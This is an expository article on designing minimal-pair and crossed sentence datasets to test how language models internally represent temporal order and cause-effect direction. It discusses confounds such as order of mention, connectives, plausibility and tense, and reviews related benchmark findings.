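# Minimal-pair datasets for testing how language models represent causal and temporal relations

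## Background: relations, features and minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ by one controlled edit, chosen to change one property and keep the rest the same. "The alarm rang before the lights failed" and "The lights failed before the alarm rang" form such a pair, because swapping the two events reverses the order in which they happened. Researchers use these pairs to look for the part of a language model that represents which event came first, or which caused the other. They run the model on both sentences and look for differences in its internal state.

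The two sentences in a pair always differ in something besides the relation. Suppose one component is strongly active on the first sentence and silent on the second. It may represent that the alarm came earlier, but it may also respond to the word "alarm" near the start of a sentence, or to "failed" right before the period. Its activity on these two sentences would be the same in each case. Most of the work in building such a dataset, or in judging a claim that rests on one, is telling these cases apart.

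### Older uses of minimal pairs

The minimal-pair method comes from grammar testing. A grammar benchmark pairs a well-formed sentence with a slightly different ill-formed one and measures how often a model gives the well-formed one the higher probability. BLiMP, an English benchmark from 2020, has 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 syntactic phenomena, and *BLiMP-RO* (2026) covers 50 phenomena in Romanian. Researchers have since used these pairs to study models' internals. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used BLiMP to locate the units that handle agreement, and *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) used it to search for internal features that mark a violation.

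Minimal-pair datasets also grew out of robustness testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small expert edits to existing test items so that the right answer changed, and found performance up to 25% lower on the edited items. One edit replaced "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career, which reversed the order of two events. They also warned that such sets can show that a model has not learned a distinction but not that it has, since a model that passes may still fail on the next edit.

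Pairs about relations, such as the alarm pair, consist of two ordinary English sentences, whereas each BLiMP pair includes an ungrammatical one. Both sentences must be acceptable if the aim is to see how a model computes something rather than how it reacts to an error. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies this principle even to grammar. In one of its pairs, "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are", but both beginnings are grammatical.

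### What there is to measure inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers to which the layer's components add their output. In a model that predicts the next token, the activation at a word depends only on that word and the words before it.

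In the alarm pair, the model has no information about the lights at the opening words "The alarm", so its activations there cannot reflect the order of events. At the last word it has all the information, but one sentence ends in "failed" and the other in "rang", so a comparison there involves different verbs as well as different orders. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, faced the same problem when they looked for grammaticality in 25 models. One of the positions they used was the closing punctuation mark, and they subtracted the average activation for each token so that the token's identity could not explain the result.

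A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that is proposed to represent a property of the text. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if its activation predicts the property and changing that activation alters what the model does. Single neurons often make poor features because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

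The autoencoder's dictionary entries have no preassigned meanings. People or other models label each entry afterwards, using the texts on which it is most active, and they can easily mistake an entry that responds to a word for one that represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of entries that respond to the token "bank" in any context, whether the text is about rivers or finance. Similarly, an entry that is most active on texts describing events in sequence might represent temporal order, or it might only detect the word "before".

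A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one sentence (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient) and measures the change in output. Researchers often express the output as a logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the rival answer. An attribution score uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching a component, without patching every component in turn.

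These tools can be used together. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) searched sparse autoencoder features for ones whose values on singular and plural nouns did not overlap. It then set such a feature to the value it would have had for the opposite grammatical number, to test whether the model's choice of verb changed to match.

### Two meanings of "causal"

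The word "causal" has two separate meanings in this field. The sentence "The pipe burst because the water froze" states a causal relation, meaning that one event brought about another. When interpretability researchers call a model component causal, they mean that altering its activation changed the model's output. A clearer name for this is an intervention effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, deal only with the second meaning. They sort claims about models by the evidence behind them. An accurate probe supports only the claim that a property is decodable from a layer. Patching supports the stronger claim that changing a given activation changes the output on the prompts tested, but it does not identify the mechanism.

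Either kind of causality can occur without the other. Intervening on a feature may strongly affect whether the model chooses "is" or "are" in a sentence that describes no cause or effect. A probe may identify sentences that state a causal relation from activations the model never uses. Anyone who describes a feature as "a causal feature for causal language" is therefore making two claims and needs evidence for both.

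### Relation direction and order of mention

A temporal relation describes when two events occur relative to each other. The standard inventory, Allen's interval algebra (1983), has 13 such relations, including overlap and containment, but the example of the alarm and the lights only concerns which started first. A causal relation normally implies a temporal one, and *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) gives its annotators the rule that a cause precedes its effect. A temporal relation doesn't imply a causal one, since an alarm can ring before the lights fail without causing the failure. When a dataset builder swaps cause and effect, the temporal order also changes, so a feature that tracks only time will respond to the swap.

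Relation direction is which event is the cause, or which happened first. Order of mention is which event appears first in the sentence, regardless of which happened first. A connective, a word that links two clauses and signals their relation, usually shows how the two correspond in a given sentence. Miao and Kan (2025) list typical connectives in *Discursive Circuits*: "because" for a reason, "so" for a result, "then" for what came next, and "previously" for what came earlier.

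An English sentence can mention two events in either order without changing the direction of the relation between them. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested models on invented events, so that knowledge of real events would not help. "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" and "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened" mention the events in opposite orders, but Wugfest comes first in time in both.

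Ordinary text, though, mostly presents events in the order they happened. This makes order of mention a risky surface cue, meaning a property of the wording that can predict the right answer without any understanding of the relation. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) annotated 360 narratives they had written for the purpose. Of the 80,406 event pairs in a before or after relation, 23.9% appeared in reverse order, so always guessing that the event mentioned first happened first would be right about three times in four.

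Brubaker and colleagues calculated that the same guess would score 92.5% on their own test for connectives that introduce the later event, such as "then" and "before", because most of these cannot move to the front of the sentence. It would score 56.4% for connectives that introduce the earlier event, such as "after" and "once". Gardner and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in a popular reading-comprehension test, where questions about the order of events tended to follow the order of the paragraph.

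There is evidence that at least some models treat the order in which events are mentioned as a cue to their causal or temporal order. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) compared stories that mention causes before effects with stories that mention effects first, and found that models relied on the order of mention to judge causation. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) found that models strongly preferred "after" to "before" as the opening word of a sentence, which fits an expectation that events are mentioned in chronological order. The same models showed no clear preference for "before" in mid-sentence, so any such expectation was inconsistent.

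### Why one pair never isolates a relation

Any two sentences that express different relations must also differ in their words or word order, or they would be the same sentence. A component that responds to that surface difference will separate the two sentences just as well as one that responds to the relation, so a better choice of pair cannot remove the difficulty.

The two sentences in the alarm pair use the same words in different positions, while Miao and Kan's pairs differ in one word. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right continuation is that he goes to the canteen; after "Bob is hungry, but", it is that the canteen is closed. Whatever patching identifies from that one contrast may carry the relation or the difference between the words "so" and "but". Moving the information into an earlier sentence and keeping the test sentence fixed doesn't avoid the problem, because the model's activations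 can differ only if something in the whole input differs.

A single pair can also miss a feature it was meant to find. For example, a feature that marks "the event mentioned first also happened first" would be useful for tracking time, but it takes the same value on both alarm sentences.

A crossed design avoids this problem by varying the relation and the cues independently. Joshi and colleagues argue, using sentiment and topic as their example, that testing whether a model keeps the two apart requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. Two more sentences largely achieve this for the alarm example: "The alarm rang after the lights failed" and "The lights failed after the alarm rang". The alarm rings first in two of the four sentences, and the lights fail first in the other two. A feature that responds to the alarm being mentioned first is active on one sentence from each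 group, so the average difference between the groups is zero. The same is true of a feature that detects "before". A feature that tracks the actual order of the two events is active on both sentences of one group and neither of the other.

In a set of four sentences, "before" still always presents the events in chronological order and "after" never does. Adding versions with the connective at the front separates the choice of connective from the order of mention and doubles the set to eight. To count as encoding the relation and not the wording, a feature must respond the same way to all wordings that share a direction and differently when the direction changes.

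Sakhawat and colleagues show how crossing two features helps separate their effects. They gave five models each story with a list of its events and asked for the relation between every two events. The order of events in the story and their order in the list could each mislead a model, and the two orders agreed for 93.3% of pairs. Raw accuracy fell on events narrated in reverse, but this drop alone could not show which order caused the errors. They therefore grouped the answers by whether each order matched chronology. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 91 to 92% of the pairs it answered when at least one order matched, and on 74% when neither did. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell to 37.5% or lower whenever the list ran against chronology, regardless of the order in the story. Both models had seemed weak on reversed narration, but the list order was the more likely cause of Gemini's errors.

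### Three kinds of edit

These datasets use three edits. The first reverses the order of events, turning "The alarm rang before the lights failed" into "The alarm rang after the lights failed". The second swaps cause and effect, turning "The pipe burst because the water froze" into "The water froze because the pipe burst". Both edits produce relation-reversing pairs. The third produces relation-preserving pairs, which serve as controls, by changing the wording but keeping the direction of the relation. For example, "The alarm rang before the lights failed" becomes "The lights failed after the alarm rang".

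In the pipe example, plausibility is a cue independent of position and connectives. Frozen water bursts pipes, but burst pipes do not usually freeze water, so the swapped sentence is implausible as well as reversed. A feature that separates the two sentences may be responding to that implausibility. Li and Kim had the same concern about grammar, because an ungrammatical sentence may also be less plausible than its grammatical counterpart. They checked their probes against separate datasets that vary plausibility and factual truth.

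The third edit removes the relation and keeps both events, as in "The pipe burst and the water froze". This relation-removed control shows how much of a response comes from the nouns and verbs alone. It is hard to write because people readily take "and" between two events to mean "and then".

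## Reversing the order of events

A larger set based on the four alarm sentences can vary the order of events and the wording separately. Writing each property as +1 or −1 makes such a set easy to check, because the properties are then related by multiplication. Let M be +1 if the sentence mentions the alarm first and −1 if it mentions the lights first. Let C be +1 for "before" and −1 for "after". Let R, the relation direction, be +1 if the alarm rang first and −1 if the lights failed first.

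| | Sentence | M | C | R | M × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The alarm rang before the lights failed. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | The lights failed before the alarm rang. | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | The alarm rang after the lights failed. | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | The lights failed after the alarm rang. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In every row, R = M × C, where M is the order of mention and C is the connective. Neither predicts R on its own, so a model has to combine the two.

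Because R is the product of M and C, a regression that includes M, C and their interaction already includes R and cannot estimate a separate effect for it. Sakhawat and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Four models were less accurate on events narrated in reverse, but reversal had no significant effect in a regression that controlled for the correct answer. The correct answer was "after" exactly when the event list put the later event first, so controlling for the answer also controlled for list order. When they instead fitted the interaction between list order and narration order, they found a significant effect in three of the four models.

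These four sentences are not enough to distinguish a "before" detector from a feature that tracks chronological order. As the last column shows, M × R, which is +1 when the sentence mentions the events in the order they happened, equals C in every row.

### Adding fronted clauses

English allows the clause with the connective to come first, which linguists call fronting. "Before the lights failed, the alarm rang" has the same connective and relation direction as sentence 1, but it mentions the lights first. Let F be +1 if the connective's clause comes second and −1 if it comes first. Sentences 1 to 4 all have F = +1, and four more with F = −1 complete the set.

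| | Sentence | M | C | F | R | M × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before the lights failed, the alarm rang. | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | Before the alarm rang, the lights failed. | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | After the lights failed, the alarm rang. | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 8 | After the alarm rang, the lights failed. | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Across all eight sentences, R = M × C × F, so the chronological-order property M × R equals C × F. A sentence presents events in chronological order when "before" is in the middle or "after" is at the front. A "before" detector and a chronological-order feature now agree on sentences 1 to 4 and disagree on sentences 5 to 8.

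Of the other two products, M × F is +1 when the alarm is in the main clause. The main clause always came first in the first four sentences, so a main-clause feature would have looked the same as an order-of-mention feature. M × C is the answer a reader would reach by assuming that the connective is always in the middle of the sentence. That shortcut is right on sentences 1 to 4 and wrong on sentences 5 to 8, so a component that relied on it would get all four of the original sentences right.

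The codes also show which pairs reverse the relation. Changing one of M, C and F while holding the other two fixed flips R. Changing two of them leaves R alone. Moving the connective's clause to the front, for example, flips both M and F, which is why sentences 1 and 5 form a relation-preserving pair. Each sentence has three relation-preserving partners and four relation-reversing ones, including one that differs in all three codes. (For sentence 1 that is sentence 7.)

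### The contrasts

The contrast for the relation is a difference of two averages:

Δ(R) = mean activation where R = +1, minus mean activation where R = −1

With eight sentences, Δ(R) is a quarter of the sum of R times the activation. Replacing R with M, C, F or one of the products gives the corresponding contrast. The seven contrasts and the overall mean together determine the eight activations. The share of the variation that follows the relation is the square of Δ(R) divided by the sum of the squares of all seven contrasts.

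Here are the contrasts for some hypothetical units, each with activation 1 on the sentences described and 0 on the rest.

| Unit is active when | R | M | C | F | C × F | M × F | M × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the alarm rang first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the sentence mentions the alarm first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the connective is "before" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
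| the text is chronological | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the sentence opens with "After" | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| "before the lights" appears | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| the input is sentence 1 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

The last two rows show why reporting Δ(R) on its own can mislead. A unit that responds to a single phrase, or even to a single sentence, has a relation contrast above zero, but unlike a relation feature, it has some other contrasts that are just as large. The relation accounts for all of the variation in the first row's unit, a third in the phrase detector and a seventh in the unit that responds only to sentence 1.

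These eight sentences cannot distinguish a unit that represents the order of events from one that responds to either "before the lights" or "after the alarm". The second unit would also match R exactly, because the connective and the event in its clause are enough to determine the order. Rearranging the same words further won't help, but using other event pairs will, since a unit tied to "the lights" should not respond to sentences about a kettle and a doorbell. Connectives with a different grammar will also help. For example, "The lights failed. Earlier, the alarm rang" has the same direction as sentence 1 and contains neither phrase.

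When a dataset uses many event pairs, the sign of R is arbitrary because either event in a pair could be assigned the alarm's role. A general feature therefore has no reason to follow R with the same sign in every pair. The model's answer to "Which happened first?" doesn't have this problem, because the logit difference between the two events should follow R in every pair. Inside the model, the chronological-order property C × F is a better candidate than R for a feature that generalizes across pairs. Such a feature wouldn't be enough to identify which event came first, but a later component could do so by combining it with the order of mention.

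The eight sentences about one event pair share nearly all their words, so they are not independent observations. It is safer to compute the contrasts within each event pair and then estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. Sakhawat and colleagues similarly resampled whole narrative passages rather than individual event pairs.

### Events that never happened

The codes assume that both events took place. An "after" clause normally implies this, but a "before" clause need not. For example, "The guard shut the valve after the tank burst" means that the tank burst, but "The guard shut the valve before the tank burst" suggests that it never did.

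This can produce a false relation contrast. Suppose a unit tracks whether the alarm definitely rang, and the model represents events in "before" clauses as uncertain. The unit is then inactive on sentences 2 and 6 and active on the other six. Sentences 2 and 6 both have R = −1, so Δ(R) is ½ even though the unit carries no information about order itself.

The most developed rules for excluding such events come from MATRES, a set of news articles labeled for the order of events. The paper that introduced it, *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (Ning, Wu and Roth, 2018), argues that annotators often disagree because they have to compare events that do not belong on one timeline. In "A passerby called the police to report the body", the call happened, but the report may not have, because the line could have been busy. The scheme puts the main story on one axis. Intentions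 and opinions go on branches, hypothetical and generic events go on parallel axes, and negated events go on none. Annotators compare two events only if they share an axis.

In a trial on about 100 events, two experts ordered only the events that both had placed on the main axis. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), whereas earlier schemes had typically reached the 0.60s. Crowd workers who later labelled the articles placed 28% of the events off the main axis. For minimal pairs, it is therefore better to choose two events from the main story, and especially to avoid a first event that could have prevented the second.

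Ning and colleagues also replaced the usual labelling question with two: could the first event have started before the second, and could the second have started before the first? A yes to both means the order is vague, and a no to both means the events started together. The same two questions would be a good test of each of the eight sentences. A sentence that does not get one yes and one no is unfit for the set, even if it seemed clear to its writer.

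### Events that last

"The alarm rang" is not an ideal event for this purpose because an alarm can start ringing before the lights fail and continue afterward.

MATRES deals with this by comparing only the starts of events. In a pilot study, half of the crowd workers passed a qualifying test on start points, but only 11% passed one on end points. Accuracy on questions with known answers was 67% for starts and 37% for ends, and each judgement took 33 seconds for starts and 52 for ends. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* has since adopted the start-point rule, telling annotators to choose "simultaneous" when two starts coincide.

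Language models have trouble in the same place. Sakhawat and colleagues broke each wrong answer down into comparisons between the starts and ends of the two events. The four main models most often made mistakes when comparing the end of the first event with the start of the second, and this comparison was wrong in 68 to 74% of errors.

However, a start-point label may not match the connective's meaning. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (2025) analyses "after" as referring to the end of the event in its clause, so at least part of the main event must follow that end. If an organist started before a choir and kept playing throughout the song, the start-point rule puts the organist first, but "The choir sang after the organist played" is false on this analysis. Momentary events, such as a fuse blowing or a glass breaking, avoid the conflict. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) took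 a similar precaution in *Burn After Reading* when they built a test of event order in picture stories, discarding stories whose captions contained verbs for states, such as "belong", "love" and "exist".

### Tense and typical order

English can mark the earlier event with verb tense, as in "The lights failed after the alarm had rung." Because this sounds natural, writers will tend to use "had rung" in exactly the sentences where the alarm came first. Tense then varies exactly with R, and no contrast can separate them. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* notes that English and Italian shift the earlier verb further into the past, whereas Russian and Japanese mark only whether the action is complete. In English, the simplest policy is to use the plain past tense in all eight sentences.

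The events themselves can also indicate their order. Ning, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Temporal Relation Extraction with a Globally Acquired Statistical Resource*, ran an automatic system over 20 years of *New York Times* articles and counted how often the event named by one verb came before the event named by another. Chopping preceded tasting in 133 cases and followed it in 8. When an article mentioned a death and then an explosion, the death was the later event 83% of the time.

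This kind of plausibility is the same for all sentences with the same R, so the eight-sentence set cannot control for it. Even the alarm example isn't neutral, since a power cut can set off an alarm. A dataset builder can look for event pairs with no usual order, or balance the collection so that R = +1 is the more likely direction in half the pairs and the less likely one in the other half. Invented events, like those of Brubaker and colleagues, remove any expectation about order, but the resulting sentences are unlike most of the model's training text.

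A simple check for leaks is to hide part of each item and see whether a classifier can still find the answer. *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras, 2021) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, using pairs such as "He left his job at 12 PM" and "He left his job before 5 PM", with variations in fronting and tense. Models trained on the second sentence alone scored 40.3%, no better than always giving the most common answer, so the second sentence did not leak the answer. Models trained on both sentences scored 99.8%, compared with 52 to 53% without the training. Templates are easy to learn, so a probe trained on some of the eight-sentence sets could also score very well on the rest by learning the template.

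### The MATRES contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues made their edits about event order by hand, on real news sentences from MATRES. Two annotators spent about 25 hours turning 239 test items into 401 edited versions. They changed the order of mention in 49% of the edits, the tense in 31%, the connective in 24% and something else in 10%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one edit could change several things.)

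The original sentence about the astronaut says that Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked". One edit moved the "once" clause to the front, which changed the order of mention but kept the relation. Another changed "once" to "before", which kept the order of mention but reversed the relation. If "once" is treated as "after", the original and its two edits make up three of the eight sentences in the crossed design. The connective alone still predicts the answer in these three, because the picking happens first in both sentences with "once" and second in the one with "before".

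Some of the edits fall outside the design. In one article, a police chief said that more than 200 people "were watching" a volleyball game. Replacing this with "would be watching" moved the watching from before the chief's statement to after it, without changing a connective or the order of mention.

The annotators targeted CogCompTime 2.0, a 2019 system built for this task, so its scores are weak evidence about current language models. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% on the original items to 63.3% on the edited ones. It got the original and every edit right in only 40.6% of the sets. If its errors had been independent, that figure would have been roughly 35%, so getting one version of a sentence right was a poor predictor of getting another right.

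Accuracy was 66.5% after changes to the order of mention, 61.8% after changes of tense and 60.0% after changes of connective. The edits overlap, and they affect the relation differently, since fronting the "once" clause preserves it and swapping the connective reverses it. The figures therefore do not establish that the system handled order of mention best. A fair comparison would need every kind of edit to be applied to the same sentences, as in the crossed design.

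### The preference for chronological mention

Sentences that mention events in the order they happened seem easier for people to understand. Politzer-Ahles, Xiang and Almeida (2017) found signs of this in the brain activity of people reading "before" and "after" sentences. A language model could learn a similar preference from its training text, but how strongly the text supports that preference depends on the kind of text. In Sakhawat and colleagues' narratives, about a quarter of the before-and-after pairs were in reverse order. Ning, Wu and colleagues reported that roughly 30 to 40% of first-mentioned events in a set of annotated news articles happened later than the event mentioned after them. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found only a weak correlation between sentence order and event order in unlabelled text.

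An early test of models, *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021), took the sentences from the brain-activity experiment, blanked out the connective, and compared the probabilities of "before" and "after". Each item had two versions, such as "___ the campaign finance laws changed, Albert ran for mayor of his city" and "Albert ran for mayor of his city ___ the campaign finance laws changed". A model with a preference for mentioning events in chronological order would favor "after" in the first version and "before" in the second. Eight models of the BERT generation gave "after" the higher probability in the first version in 68 to 95% of items, and "before" the higher probability in the second in 24 to 56%. They matched the chronological pattern in both versions in 20 to 41% of items, where guessing would give 25%.

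The models may prefer to mention events in chronological order even though those last figures show almost no preference, because a bias toward one order of events, or toward the word "after" in general, could have hidden it. Both versions keep the law change in the connective's clause, so choosing the same word twice means choosing the same order of events twice. A model that strongly favored the laws changing first would pick "after" both times and fail. In all eight models, the rate of meeting both conditions was lower than the product of the two separate rates, as one would expect if the same word tended to be chosen in both positions.

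Newer results suggest such a preference more clearly. Song and colleagues showed multimodal models a sequence of pictures and asked whether a sentence described the order of two events correctly. True statements with "before" or "then" mention the events in the order of the pictures, while those with "after" or "earlier" reverse that order. The five best models averaged 63.8% with "before" and 59.6% with "after", and 61.0% with "then" and 56.7% with "earlier", where guessing gives 50%.

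Song and colleagues attribute this result to the order of mention matching the order of events. However, their connectives never introduced a fronted clause, so their design, like the first four alarm sentences, cannot rule out that "before" is simply an easier word than "after". The second pair of connectives makes that less likely, because "then" would also have to be easier than "earlier". Fronted "after" clauses would settle the question. If the benefit comes from chronological order, "after" should be easier than "before" at the start of a sentence.

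In their October 2026 results, Sakhawat and colleagues found that when a story told two events in reverse, about three quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite followed the order of narration, compared with 47% for Qwen3.7-Flash. The order of narration alone was not enough to mislead the stronger models. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern as DeepSeek, with accuracy that held steady when either the story or the event list reversed the chronological order but dropped to 71% when both did.

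Consistent answers do not rule out this habit, because a model that took every text to be chronological would never contradict itself when asked about the same sentence in both directions. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, reported that models often confused "before" with "after" and gave incompatible answers about the same events. At least one newer model rarely contradicts itself. Sakhawat and colleagues asked for the relation between each pair of events in both directions, and DeepSeek's two answers conflicted in only 0.3% of cases, against 37.6% for Qwen. DeepSeek was still wrong on about a quarter of the relations it gave.

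On the eight alarm sentences, that model would be right exactly half the time, because four of them are chronological and four are not. This balance is easy to lose. Brubaker and colleagues rotated their invented event names so that a bias towards any one name would score no better than chance. But this did not control for position, so always choosing the first-mentioned event still worked for most of the connectives that introduce the later event. They concluded that they could not tell from behaviour alone whether their models used this position rule, and that finding out would require intervening on the models' internals.

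## Swapping cause and effect

Swapping a cause and its effect usually makes a sentence implausible, whereas swapping the order of two events in time often does not. For example, "The power failed because the storm hit" is plausible, but "The storm hit because the power failed" reverses the causal relation and is also absurd. A unit that distinguishes the two sentences may therefore only be tracking plausibility.

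Crossing the relation with the order of mention, as in the alarm set, does not solve this. "The storm hit, so the power failed" is as sensible as the first version with "because", and "The power failed, so the storm hit" is as absurd as the second. In every wording, the storm is a plausible cause and the power failure is not. One kind of feature does escape the problem. A unit that marks "the cause comes first in the sentence" is active on one plausible and one absurd sentence out of the four, so plausibility cannot explain its activity. (Separating it from a detector of the word "so" still takes sentences that open with "because".)

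A model's representation of plausibility can overlap with its representations of other properties. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 short arguments that varied in whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether it was true in the real world. Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 61% of the valid arguments with false ones. The researchers then computed a validity direction by subtracting the model's average activation on arguments it labeled invalid from its average on those it labeled valid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way, using statements the model labeled true or false. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction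 to the activations also changed the model's validity judgments.

The storm sentences could produce the same result. A direction computed from them might represent plausibility, and intervening on it could still change a model's answers about causes, so that change would not show what the direction represents.

The measure of bias that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for validity also works for causes. Suppose a model has to say whether, according to a text, the storm caused the power failure. The builder varies both the right answer and the plausibility of the proposed cause, and computes two differences:

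D(yes) = accuracy on plausible claims minus accuracy on implausible claims, where the right answer is yes

D(no) = accuracy on implausible claims minus accuracy on plausible claims, where the right answer is no

The content effect is the average of the two. It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility alone determines every answer. On the validity task, Qwen2.5-32B had a content effect of 0.348 when it answered directly and 0.096 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

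### Events that can cause each other

The most natural remedy is to choose events that could plausibly cause each other.

| Sentence | Mentioned first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ann left because Ben shouted. | Ann's leaving | Ben's shout |
| Ben shouted because Ann left. | Ben's shout | Ann's leaving |
| Ann left, so Ben shouted. | Ann's leaving | Ann's leaving |
| Ben shouted, so Ann left. | Ben's shout | Ben's shout |

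All four sentences are believable, and neither the connective nor the order of mention predicts which event is the cause. The set cannot grow to eight as the alarm set did, because "so" does not move to the front of a sentence. Adding "Because Ben shouted, Ann left" and "Because Ann left, Ben shouted" brings the total to six, but the cause then comes first in four of them. Counting the two sentences with "because" in the middle twice makes the two orders equally frequent.

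Pairs that remain plausible when cause and effect are swapped are scarce, and they over-represent interactions between people. Two people can each react to the other, whereas a burst pipe doesn't cause frost. A feature identified using only sentences about people might therefore represent their motives and not respond to physical causes such as storms.

The two directions are also rarely equally likely, so a builder should measure the difference. For *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) joined 600 pairs of sentences with each of four connectives in both orders, and 15 native speakers rated the acceptability of each of the 4,800 results from 1 to 10. A builder with ratings like these can keep only the pairs that score about the same both ways.

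Language models can do some of the screening. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of causal relations in passages, and showed three models each cause and effect without the passage. They kept a pair only if all three models answered that there was no inherent causal link. This screen, a length filter and human review together removed over 90% of the starting pool. The screen keeps a model from answering from general knowledge, but it does not show that the two directions are equally believable. A pair could pass because both directions seem unlikely, even if one is much stranger than the other.

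### Invented names

Invented names such as Wugfest and Daxday remove the difference in plausibility and let dataset builders produce as many pairs as they need.

The main drawback is that models may do the task badly, in which case there may be no feature to find. For "because", "so" and similar connectives, Brubaker and colleagues asked about preferences instead of events. For instance, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. Of 17 models, 13 beat chance by at least five percentage points on both reasons and results, but only one, a model tuned for reasoning, scored above 75% on both. When real things replaced the invented ones, scores rose and larger models did better, whereas size had made no clear difference with invented things. Part of that gain probably comes from the old shortcut, since a model that already knows mangos are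 fruits can answer without using the connective.

Even invented names can carry associations. As Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge, a model processes an invented word as a string of familiar pieces, so "Wugfest" still contains "fest". *Think Fast* (2026) includes a causal test with fictional substances. In one problem, "Dextranol" becomes active when "Rexvultane" is toxic, and both names sound like drugs. Rotating the names through both roles keeps such associations from favouring one direction.

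A feature that works on invented names may fail on ordinary text, so it also needs to be tested on real events. Reversible pairs such as Ann and Ben are well suited to that test.

### A world that contradicts common sense

The third remedy keeps the storm and the power failure but reverses which one causes the other. A text can begin, "In this valley, every power failure brings on a storm", so the reader should then expect "The storm hit because the power failed".

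*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* used stories of this kind. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which increases happiness, which improves cognitive function. The stories all mentioned causes before effects, so a tendency to treat events mentioned earlier as causes could not explain any errors. GPT-4o answered questions about causes well when the story agreed with common sense and poorly when it did not.

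GPT-4o could still recover the stated relations. When the researchers asked it to list every causal link in the story and took the answer from that list, it did about as well on the strange stories as on the ordinary ones. The benefit disappeared when they gave it both the list and the story. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used a probe on questions that contradict common sense and found that models' hidden states can also hold an answer that their replies do not.

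For minimal pairs, this remedy works only as far as the model adopts the rule. A builder can write one preamble for the ordinary world and one for the reversed world, and follow each with the sentence in both causal directions. The sentence then fits its preamble in two of the four texts, so a unit that tracks this fit can be distinguished from one that tracks direction. However, real-world plausibility still changes with direction, because the model has read about storms and power cuts many times but about the valley only once.

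Reasoning under a false premise is also harder. On open questions about long chains of consequences, *The Illusion of What If* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 64.62, the best of six models, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Accepting one invented rule for the length of a sentence is a much simpler task, so these scores are a poor guide to performance on minimal pairs.

A dataset can include all three kinds of content. CLadder, a set of formal questions about causes, divides its items into those that agree with common sense, those that contradict it and those with nonsense content, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) scores models on each group separately. A feature for causal direction should respond the same way to all three groups.

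### "Because" as evidence

"The storm hit, because the power failed" can be read sensibly if the speaker is giving the power failure as evidence that there was a storm. On that reading the storm is still the cause, so the swap does not reverse cause and effect.

Readers look for the evidence reading mainly when the causal one is absurd, so the mislabelled sentences collect in the reversed half of the dataset. A model that interprets them sensibly will then seem to ignore the reversal. "So" also allows both readings, and "The power is off, so the storm must have hit" has the evidence one.

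Readers are less likely to take "because" as introducing evidence if the sentence has no comma before it and avoids "must have". Putting the "because" clause first helps more, and "It was because the power failed that the storm hit" almost rules out the evidence reading. Dataset builders can also ask readers why the storm hit, according to the sentence. Readers who answer that the sentence gives no cause have taken "because" as introducing evidence.

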